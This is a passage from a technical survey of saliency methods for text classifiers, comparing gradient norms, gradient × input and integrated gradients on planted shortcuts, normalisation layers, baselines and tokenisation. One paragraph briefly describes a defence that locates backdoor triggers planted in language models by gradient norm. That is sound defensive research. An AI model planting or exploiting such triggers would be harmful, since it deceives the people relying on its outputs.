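| LSTM, mean | .28 | .23 | .28 | .25 | .27 | .20 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.0 | .76 | .92 | 1.0 | .35 | .81 | 1.0 | .68 | .88 |
| Random ranking | .06 | .10 | .10 | .00 | .01 | .01 | .03 | .07 | .06 |

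For BERT, the L2 norm scored at least .99 on seven of the nine datasets, and the L1 norm did equally well. The mean gradient scored between .34 and .46, even when the researchers used probabilities instead of logits. The norm also beat LIME on the two-token shortcuts, where LIME's precision ranged from .59 to .88 with 3,000 masked copies of each text. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, and even its best version did much worse than the norm overall.

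The LSTM results are very different. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, while the norm's precision was about .5 on all six two-token datasets, meaning that its top two tokens included, on average, one of the two planted ones. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

A method can get a perfect result on a simple shortcut and do poorly on a slightly harder one. On IMDB, gradient × input for the LSTM scored 1.0 on the single-token shortcut but .35 on the token-in-context shortcut. Its mean rank on the harder shortcut was 212, worse than 161 for a random ranking. An auditor reading down such a list would probably give up long before reaching both tokens.

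For BERT on SST-2, gradient × input ranked the single planted token first in 29% of the texts, and the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must therefore have been about 24, which is near the bottom for a typical SST-2 sentence. On IMDB, the same calculation gives an average rank of about 257, also near the bottom for a typical review. So gradient × input often scored the token that determined the label as the strongest evidence against that label.

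The conflicting scores for "eastwood" fit this pattern. Ranking by absolute value, as Denil and colleagues did for film reviews, would probably recover many of the missed tokens, but Bastings and colleagues don't report that variant. Using absolute values would also discard the sign, which is the main reason to prefer gradient × input to a norm.

The norm's success on BERT shows only how often it finds a shortcut that exists, because every text in the test contained one. The experiment didn't measure how often the norm puts an ordinary word first when there is no shortcut, and some word always ranks first. The high norm of "eastwood" is therefore a reason to test the name, for example by substituting another, but it doesn't establish that the classifier had learned a rule about it. A substitution would also show in which direction the name pushes the prediction.

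The planted rules were also unusually clean, because they always determined the label and used tokens with no other meaning. An identity term or an actor's name has other uses and only sometimes predicts the label. The experiment covered only English texts and two-class tasks, with one training run per model, and both BERT and the LSTM are old designs. However, developers who can retrain their classifier can repeat the procedure with it and choose the pooling rule that works best for that classifier.

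### A success rate of 12%

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues got far worse results with BERT in a concurrent experiment, reported in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). In 30% of the training examples, they inserted "dragon" into positive SST reviews and "lizard" into negative ones, and they counted how often the planted word received the highest score. It did so in 12.1% of cases with gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

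Bastings and colleagues blame the pooling rule. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components for both methods because they wanted scores that could separate positive from negative influence. The mean had done poorly on BERT in the planted-shortcut test.

Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with mean gradients, Bastings and colleagues found the single token in 41% to 43% of SST-2 texts, more than three times as often. The two experiments also differed in how they set the labels. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so a classifier could label them correctly from the other words. For IMDB ratings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked that their classifier used the shortcut by inverting the rating, which changed the predicted label in 34% of reviews, but they report no such check for "dragon" and "lizard". If the classifier relied only partly on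 those words, some of the low scores may have been correct.

For the IMDB ratings, which the classifier was confirmed to rely on, a number was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of reviews with mean gradients and 78% with integrated gradients. Ranking in the top five is easier than ranking first, but this suggests that the 12% figure understates what even a poor pooling rule can find.

### Newer and decoder-only models

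Results for BERT may not carry over to most current large language models, which are decoder-only. Each token in a decoder-only model can draw only on earlier tokens, while in BERT it can also draw on later ones. A decoder-only model's prediction comes from the last position.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the gradient norm with gradient × input on both types of model. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and each saliency map explained the difference between the two forms' logits. They counted a map as correct if one of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The table shows the proportion of correct maps for each method. It includes AttnLRP for comparison, which passes the logit back through the network layer by layer and divides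 it among the tokens.

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | .775 | .292 | .775 | .080 |
| BERT large | .555 | .212 | .641 | .080 |
| GPT-2 small | .592 | .262 | .705 | .277 |
| GPT-2 XL | .579 | .321 | .779 | .277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .283 | .365 | .884 | .241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .275 | .377 | .885 | .241 |

The norm does much better than gradient × input on BERT and better by a smaller margin on GPT-2. On Llama 3.2, the norm does worse than gradient × input and barely better than chance. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the results differ so much between model families.

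Unlike in the planted-shortcut test, nobody forced these models to use the subject. The researchers assumed that a model that picks the right verb form does so by looking at the subject, but a model could sometimes use other cues. Even so, AttnLRP's results make it hard to blame the norm's failure on that assumption. If Llama had ignored the subject, we wouldn't expect a method that reflected its computation to highlight the subject in 88% of sentences.

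Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more realistic shortcuts in a decoder-only model. They inserted the names of real actors into short extracts from IMDB reviews, pairing one name with positive reviews and another with negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the extracts. With the names in just 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor in a positive review with the one paired with negative reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the classifier relied on the names almost completely.

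Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether saliency scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one in the same 1,000 positive reviews. Integrated gradients separated the two less well than both LIME and a new method that follows the attention heads with the strongest direct effect on the label. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The researchers used absolute values, so a wrong sign can't explain the weak result. They didn't test gradient norms, the best method for BERT, so it's unknown how well gradient norms would do on planted shortcuts in a decoder-only classifier.

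*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) still uses the norm in a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to force a particular output. Part of the defence scores each token by the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. A one-word trigger is much like the single-token shortcut, so the BERT results support this choice for BERT-like models. The Llama results are a reason to test it again before relying on it for other models.

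### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In all of these experiments, the researchers graded the maps against an answer they already had. An auditor usually has to work out whether the highlights point to a shortcut at all.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image classifiers. They trained some models to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and others to ignore it. Adding the signal to images of other classes switched the prediction to the class associated with the signal more than 85% of the time in models trained to rely on it, and less than 10% of the time in the others. They then measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical.

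For hand X-rays with the tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 if the model relied on the tag and 0.56 if it didn't. For a dog-breed classifier, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps looked slightly more suspicious when the model ignored the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. In text, a map could similarly highlight an unusual word or a name that the classifier doesn't rely on, and the planted-shortcut test would not have detected this.

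Images without the tag were no more helpful. On the hand X-rays, gradient maps from the two kinds of model differed, with a similarity of 0.37 (weak by the paper's rule of thumb), but an auditor normally has just one model and no clean copy to compare it with. The methods also worked poorly when the signal was a blurred background, which has no distinct visible mark. Similarly, a text classifier might react to the length of a comment, which no single highlighted word would reveal.

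Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For models that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. It was still 3 when participants had been told about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty models.

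*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this.

For text, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a small study with nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning. The students looked at reviews that a classifier had got wrong because of planted adjectives, first names or pronouns, and they could try out their own inputs. They identified the planted words with 31.6% accuracy using integrated gradients, and with 47.0% accuracy when the highlights were on influential training examples instead. The students knew they were looking for words correlated with sentiment, and many auditors know less than that.

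Reading saliency maps one at a time may be part of the difficulty. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, instead represented each text in a dataset by its five tokens with the highest L2 gradient norm, then grouped the texts with a standard clustering algorithm. Among 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, one of the five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a numeric rating, and they made up half of all the reviews with such ratings. Clustering by word statistics or by BERT's representation of each text produced no comparable group.

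Researchers already knew about the IMDB ratings, but the same approach also found a less obvious pattern in Wikipedia Toxicity, where a tight group of non-toxic comments all began with "redirect talk:". These comments were automatically generated and made up more than 1% of the test set, and a classifier could learn little about toxic language from them. No one had to specify the phrase beforehand, but a person still had to inspect the group and recognise what the comments shared.

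Ebert and colleagues then checked whether highlighted words affected the classifier's output. They took the ten terms with the highest average scores in toxic training comments and inserted them one at a time into 10,000 non-toxic ones. The probability of "toxic" rose by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for terms chosen by their statistical association with the label and 0.06 for a list of identity terms. Masking the ten terms in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34. The high-scoring terms clearly affected the output, but that doesn't make them shortcuts, since a toxicity classifier should respond to insults. The method also ignores word order, so it would miss a rule that depends on which of two words comes first.

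Pezeshkpour and colleagues likewise combined maps with a check on the model, using tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They added up integrated gradients scores over misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a list of hate-speech terms. The top tokens were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Masking one of these changed between 7.1% and 13.6% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random token, so the classifier did depend on punctuation and function words to some extent. But masking "white" had the largest effect of any token tested, changing 33.3% of predictions. That word was not on the integrated gradients list, and the researchers found it only by applying gradients to the most influential training examples.

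## Embeddings, normalisation layers and baselines

In the planted-shortcut test, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but in BERT it ranked the planted token first in only 29% of SST-2 texts. A probable cause is that one of BERT's first operations rescales every token's vector to a standard size.

### The length of an embedding

Gradient × input depends on the lengths of both vectors and on the angle θ between them:

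$$g_i\cdot x_i = \|g_i\|\,\|x_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

If two tokens have equally long gradients at the same small angle to their embeddings, the token with the longer embedding gets the higher score. In integrated gradients, the relevant length is that of the difference between the embedding and the baseline, which is the embedding itself when the baseline is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues use this to justify the zero baseline for text. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They admit that a row of zero vectors is not a valid text. The argument suits a classifier that adds up the embeddings and applies one weight vector to the sum, because a short vector can barely change the sum.

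It doesn't suit transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and most current language models. Transformers contain normalisation layers, and BERT's type is LayerNorm, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in one token's vector, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two vectors that point the same way produce almost identical outputs, whatever their lengths. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that all of the layer's outputs lie on one ellipsoid. Where normalisation comes first, a short embedding therefore does not mean that the word is unimportant.

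*Observable Propagation* (2023) shows that gradients through LayerNorm are inversely proportional to the norm of the input vector. For example, a toy function might divide a vector by its norm and output the first component. For (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), with a norm of 0.16. For (6, 8), the output is still 0.6, but the gradient norm is 0.08. Gradient × input, summed over the components, is zero for both vectors. For (3, 4), the two terms are 0.384 and −0.384.

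Gradient norms therefore depend on vector length too, but in reverse, so the shorter of two vectors with the same direction gets the higher gradient norm. This may have affected the planted-shortcut test, because the special tokens were new to the vocabulary and could have had unusually short or long vectors.

### Conservation, attention and LayerNorm

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the parts of a transformer that distort gradient × input. They tested each component for conservation, the requirement that the scores of all inputs add up to the output. For a single component, this means that the relevance entering it should equal the relevance leaving it, where a vector's relevance is its dot product with its gradient. Attention heads and LayerNorm both failed this test.

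An attention head computes each new vector as a weighted average of token vectors, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from match scores $q_{ij}$, which measure how well token $i$ fits what position $j$ is looking for. A token therefore influences the result by two routes, through its own vector in the average and through its effect on the weights. Gradient × input counts both. If the vectors and match scores each average to zero, the totals are related by

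$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q,x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $x'_j$ is the vector at the position that does the looking. The last term is an error, positive or negative, and it is rarely zero because the match scores depend on the vectors. Some heads consequently count for too much in the saliency map and others for too little.

For LayerNorm, the result is more drastic:

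$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}(x)}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

When ε is 10⁻⁵ and the variance is 0.01, only 0.1% of the relevance remains. The rest cancels, as it did for (3, 4). Ali and colleagues write the averages over tokens, whereas LayerNorm averages over the components of one token's vector, but the algebra is the same.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), a study of image transformers, traces both failures to multiplication and division. When attention multiplies vectors by weights, the gradient × input scores for each product add up to twice the output, as they did for $x_1x_2$. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, and for any quotient $a/b$ the numerator scores $a/b$ and the denominator $-a/b$, so the total is zero.

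Ali and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants when computing the gradient. The model's predictions stay the same, and the change takes only a few words of code. If the length of (3, 4) is held at 5, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

To test the remedy on text, they started from a row of placeholder tokens, restored the original tokens in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

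| Order of restoring tokens | Hate detection in tweets | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .640 | .664 |
| Gradient × input | .772 | .847 |
| Attention weights constant | .797 | .855 |
| LayerNorm factor constant | .829 | .907 |
| Both constant | .838 | .908 |

LayerNorm accounts for most of the improvement, and for nearly all of it on SST-2. The corrected scores were also faster to compute, taking 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence compared with 0.017 for gradient × input.

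The benefit was less clear for images. Mehri and colleagues used a similar correction that also covers other components. In a deletion test on four datasets, it raised the average for plain gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1 (random saliency scores got 26.9), and it made the result worse on medical X-rays. A method that combines gradients from every layer improved much more, from 48.1 to 62.8.

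Holding attention weights constant gives a word no credit for directing attention to other words, even when that is the main reason it matters. The totals come closer to adding up partly because the method leaves out this way that tokens influence each other.

### What this means for BERT

The LayerNorm result has a striking consequence for BERT, which builds each token's vector by adding a word vector $w_i$, a position vector $p_i$ and a segment vector $t_i$, the last of which distinguishes the first passage from the second in tasks with two. It normalises the sum before the first attention layer:

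$$s_i=w_i+p_i+t_i,\qquad h_i=\text{LayerNorm}(s_i)$$

Leaving ε aside, multiplying $s_i$ by any positive number $c$ doesn't change $h_i$, so it doesn't change the logit either. The derivative of the logit with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, and by the chain rule that derivative is gradient × input:

$$0=\frac{d}{dc}\,f(c\,s_i)\Big|_{c=1}=g_i\cdot s_i$$

Every token's summed vector thus scores about zero, no matter how much the token matters. Because the three vectors are simply added, they share the gradient $g_i$, and it follows that

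$$g_i\cdot w_i=-\,g_i\cdot(p_i+t_i)$$

The score for the word vector alone equals the combined score for the position and segment vectors, with the sign reversed. It shows whether the logit would rise if the word vector grew relative to the other two, not what would happen if the word were deleted. Setting $w_i$ to zero would leave $p_i+t_i$, and LayerNorm would rescale that sum to the usual size.

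Integrated gradients with an all-zero sum as the baseline don't solve the problem. The path multiplies every $s_i$ by the same α, which rises from 0 to 1, so $h_i$ and the logit stay constant from the first step onwards. At $\alpha s_i$ the gradient is $g_i/\alpha$. With $m$ steps, the score of the word vector is

$$w_i\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{g_i}{k/m}=\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\Big)\,g_i\cdot w_i$$

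The factor in brackets is the same for every token: 5.19 with 100 steps and 7.49 with 1,000. Integrated gradients therefore rank the tokens in exactly the same order as gradient × input. If the method scores the full sum instead of the word vector, the scores are only tiny remainders due to ε, but their order is still the same. These results require ε to be far smaller than the variance at the first step. With 1,000 steps, that variance is a millionth of the original. BERT's standard ε of 10⁻¹² is small enough.

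Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results fit it. On all nine BERT datasets, gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients had the same precision to two decimal places, and their mean ranks differed by at most one. The researchers noticed that a single integration step did as well as 1,000. Using probabilities instead of logits made no difference to the zero-baseline scores, although it did with other baselines. This also follows from the derivation, because if the prediction stays constant along the path, so does the factor $p(1-p)$. In the LSTM, which has no such normalisation, the two methods differed, with precisions of .68 and .95 on the token-in-context shortcut in Wikipedia Toxicity.

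The derivation applies only if the whole sum shrinks to zero. If only the word vectors shrink and the position vectors stay fixed, LayerNorm's output changes along the path and the two methods should disagree. It also matters where the gradient is taken. Gradient × input did much better than random in Ali and colleagues' experiments, which used the position-encoded vectors in the first layer. If those vectors had already passed through the first LayerNorm, the exact cancellation would not have occurred.

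Developers can detect the problem by checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and advise adding steps if the scores don't add up. More steps would hardly help here, because almost the whole difference arises between zero and the first step.

### Llama and Qwen

Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. Its output also doesn't depend on the length of the input vector, and *Spike No More* (2023) finds the same inverse relation between gradient and input size as for LayerNorm. But the derivation for BERT doesn't carry over directly, because these models put the layer in a different place. They normalise a copy of the vector before each attention or feed-forward block, then add the block's output to the unnormalised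 original. Doubling an embedding therefore doubles its weight relative to what the blocks add, and the logit can change.

These models also encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, so they have no position vector to offset the word vector. Gradient × input is therefore neither zero for every token nor the negative of a position score. Partial cancellation can still occur, because each block divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Arras and colleagues note that a rule like the one for LayerNorm, which holds the denominator constant, also works for RMSNorm.

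Uncorrected gradient × input is still in use. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by how they attribute their answers to the words of a question, uses it by default, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Zero, [MASK] or [PAD]

With a baseline other than zero, the path no longer just rescales the input, so LayerNorm's output changes along the way. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues replaced every token except the markers at the beginning and end of the text with either [MASK] or [PAD]. [MASK] marks the blanks that BERT learned to fill in during its original training, and [PAD] fills short texts up to a common length. The table gives the precision on the planted shortcuts, with attributions computed on the logit using 100 steps.

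| Baseline | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| [MASK] | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 | .69 | .50 | .47 |
| [PAD] | .79 | .27 | .14 | .28 | .47 | .27 | .36 | .46 | .18 |

The [MASK] baseline did at least as well as the zero baseline on every dataset. [PAD] was the best baseline for single tokens in SST-2, but on IMDB it found the planted token in 28% of reviews, compared with 99% for [MASK]. On ordered pairs in SST-2, [PAD] barely beat a random ranking. An auditor could therefore find or miss the same shortcut depending on a setting that many users leave at its default. Even [MASK] was less reliable when the researchers used probabilities, and its precision for single tokens in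 SST-2 fell from .71 to .48.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, prefer [MASK] for a different reason. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. The output was 0.05 for a row of 25 [MASK] tokens and 0.80 for a row of 25 [PAD] tokens. For a single token it was about 1.4 with either, so neither is neutral for very short texts. A baseline with an output near zero can also still contain information. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that it scores zero for "elephant".

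*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The model is based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The researchers removed the highest-scoring words from texts in four collections and measured how much the output changed, then repeated the test keeping only those words. [MASK] was consistently the worst baseline, though by a small margin. Zero, [PAD] and the average embedding were about equal, and the researchers chose zero because the model's output for it was generally the closest to zero.

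The two studies used different models and tests, and only the planted-shortcut test had a known answer. They may also have meant different things by "zero". In a BERT-like model, a developer can set the word vectors to zero and keep the position vectors, set the sum of all the embeddings to zero, or set the vectors to zero after normalisation. Each choice gives a different path, so a "zero baseline" result is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. In the RoBERTa experiment, the zero-baseline scores came close to the required total with 300 steps, which would be surprising if the path had only rescaled the summed vectors before LayerNorm.

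Decoder-only models usually have no [MASK] token, so Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zero vectors or [PAD] instead. Madsen and colleagues object that such models never learned to treat either as the absence of information. Their own model learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, which gives [MASK] that meaning, but an auditor can't add this step to a classifier that someone else has already trained.

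### Paths that leave the vocabulary

Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients uses gradients mostly at points that don't correspond to any word. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the straight line from [MASK] or [PAD] to "good" runs mostly through the space between them. The model wasn't trained on these intermediate vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it treats real text. The scores can still add up to the correct total, but how that total is divided among the tokens depends partly on the model's behaviour on these vectors.

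Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method starts at the input word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an "anchor" word. It adjusts any components of the anchor's embedding that don't lie between those of the input word and the baseline, and uses the result as the next point on the path. It then repeats the search from the anchor. For BERT on SST-2, one version reduced the average distance between the path's points and the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.173.

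To evaluate the scores, the researchers removed the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. For BERT on SST-2, it fell by 0.237 with the straight path and by 0.292 with the better of their two versions. Across three measures, they report better results than the other methods for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Whether closeness to real words explains the gain is less certain. The correlation between the distance and one of the quality measures averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, but each correlation was based on only three methods. When the researchers drew the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they still got about 90% of the improvement on that measure for one model on IMDB. They take this as evidence that points near any word are better than points on the straight line, but leaving the line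 could also help for some other reason.

Adding points makes the total less accurate on the new path. With a straight path, the gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total fell from 8.1% with 10 points to 0.7% with 300. With the path through anchors, it rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because extra points make the path longer instead of filling it in more densely. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduces the error. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured much larger median errors for the path through anchors on sentiment tasks, from 30% to 110%. Their variant spaces the points evenly along the straight line, then moves each one towards a nearby word, which reduced the error to between 15% and 31%.

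That variant also found more influential words, but it used [MASK] where Sanyal and Ren had used [PAD], so the improvement can't be attributed to the new path alone. Both methods must search for neighbours at every point for every word, and the later one needs more computation.

Sequential integrated gradients instead change one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding, leaving the rest of the text intact. Only one token at a time is a blend of the two, and its score resembles an occlusion score for that word in context. However, the scores no longer add up to the total, and each word needs its own path. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per short text, against 0.45 for the ordinary method. The sequential method did better on only one of their two measures, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. To save time on the longer texts, they used 50 steps instead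 of 300, which may have slightly disadvantaged the sequential method.

### Attention sinks and special tokens

Decoder-only models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of its content, which *BOS Summary* (2026) calls an attention sink. Many models place a marker at the start of a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a model always had this marker in training, removing it later removed the sink and greatly reduced the model's performance. If the model was trained without the marker, a slightly weaker sink formed on whatever token came first.

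As a result, saliency scores might concentrate on the first token. This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because if a model works badly without its start marker, deleting the marker really does have a large effect. But the marker's score doesn't explain why the model called one comment hateful and another harmless. The risk is more serious in models without a start marker, where the sink falls on the first word. If a comment opens with "Muslims", that word might get a high score simply because of its position. An auditor could check this by putting a neutral word in front and seeing whether the high score moves to it.

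*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient norms for decoder-only models, computed for a single logit or for other quantities. One version takes the gradient in the direction to which the model's full set of next-word probabilities is most sensitive. Another uses the length of the model's final vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. On two next-word and translation benchmarks with six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, these two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. The benchmarks didn't include sentiment or hate speech, where an auditor usually wants to explain one label rather than the full range of possible next words.

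Integrated gradients have also done well on large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to select tokens for steering a model's output, and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. But selecting tokens for steering is a different task from explaining a classification, and the result doesn't rule out attribution concentrating on the first token.

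A baseline that keeps a special token's own embedding, as in the [MASK] and [PAD] experiments on BERT, prevents that token from dominating the saliency map. The difference between input and baseline is zero for that token, so its score is zero too. This zero follows from the formula and is not evidence that the model ignores the token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise, but this could hide real dependence, such as the reliance on punctuation that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found in their tweet classifier.

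*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method that combines gradients with attention, but replaces the sharply peaked attention weights with the underlying match scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This spreads the highlights more evenly over the text. However, the model used the peaked weights to make its prediction, so a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful.

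## How splitting words into tokens changes the map

Saliency methods score tokens, but auditors usually want scores for words. If a group's name is a single token, the map can show its score directly. If a rarer name is split into three tokens, someone has to choose how to combine the three scores, and that choice can move the name from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Where a tokeniser cuts

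A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 30,000 in the English BERT. Many tokenisers build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text as a new unit, until the vocabulary is full. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" may become "the". BERT's variant, WordPiece, adds the pair that most increases the probability of the training text. A third approach starts with too many units and removes the least useful ones.

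All three rely on frequency rather than meaning. Common English words get their own tokens, while the tokeniser splits rare surnames, new slang and misspellings into shorter units. Different models can also split the same word differently. Truong and colleagues cite "anticlinal", which BERT splits into "anti", "clin" and "al", GPT-4 into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama 2 into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal".

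The usual measure of splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. It tends to be high in languages that build long words out of many parts. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives an example in which the Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") becomes four tokens and the sentence containing it has a fertility of 2.17.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary doesn't always split fewer words. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) found that XLM-R, whose vocabulary of 250,000 tokens covers 100 languages, split 26.1% of English words, while the English model RoBERTa, with a vocabulary of 50,000, split 7.6%.

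The number of tokens also depends on the writing system. GPT-2's tokeniser starts from bytes instead of characters, and each Hindi letter takes three bytes. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, while Llama 3 models need 2.5 times as many.

### Joining the pieces

Suppose a name splits into three pieces with scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the same comment contains "awful" as a single token with a score of 0.25.

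| Rule | Name | "awful" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.25 | Name |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.25 | "awful" |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 0.25 | Name |

Summing token scores and taking their maximum can also rank words differently. A name split into five tokens scoring 0.1 each would rank above "awful" by the sum (0.5) but below it by the maximum (0.1).

Summing gradient norms favours long words. Norms are never negative, so if all tokens have similar norms, a three-piece word scores about three times as high as a one-piece word. With signed scores, the sum makes long words' scores more variable without biasing them in either direction. If the scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum for a three-piece word would have a standard deviation of 1.73, so long words would appear more often at both ends of the ranking. The mean would have a standard deviation of only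 0.58. The mean favours short words when the effect comes from one piece, because it divides that piece's score by the number of pieces. The maximum favours long words because they have more chances of a high score. If the noise were normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 0 for one piece and 0.85 for three.

The best rule for combining token scores into a word score depends on what the token scores measure. For integrated gradients, only the sum preserves completeness. For both integrated gradients and gradient × input, the sum is exactly the score the word would get if the method treated its pieces' embeddings as one long vector. For the L2 gradient norm, treating the pieces as one vector means taking the square root of the sum of squares, so norms of 3 and 4 combine to 5. The result is the steepest slope when both pieces can change.

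No rule for joining token scores into a word score is reliable for occlusion. If a classifier can detect a slur from either of its two pieces, removing one piece doesn't change the prediction, so each piece scores zero, like the two redundant insults earlier. The whole word then also scores zero under any rule.

### What published studies do

There is no standard rule for combining the scores of a word's pieces into one score for the word. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, adds up the pieces' SHAP scores, explicitly to preserve additivity. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, average the scores of the pieces of a word such as "ailments", which BERT splits into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" (## marks a piece that continues a word). But when they score whole sentences, they add up the token scores. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations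 for Interpretable NLP*, take the maximum for gradient norms, integrated gradients and occlusion. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, rank and mask individual tokens in their main comparison, without combining them into words.

Two studies could therefore apply the same method to the same classifier and report different top words because they combined token scores differently. This choice won't always affect a paper's conclusions. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into scores for whole examples within a prompt, and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum. However, a trend across many prompts can stay the same even when the choice changes the order of the words in a single comment.

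It may be better to choose the unit before calculating the scores. For methods that alter parts of a recording, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that altering whole words gave much more consistent results than scoring small segments and joining them afterwards. Zafar and colleagues point out that SHAP can likewise drop whole sentences instead of single tokens, which leaves far fewer combinations to sample.

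Scoring sentences instead of tokens also made the maps more stable. Zafar and colleagues trained BERT twice on IMDB from different random starting points, and the two models' maps agreed more closely on the most important sentences than on the most important tokens. But a sentence score can't show whether a hate-speech classifier reacted to a group's name or to the insult next to it.

### Negation inside words

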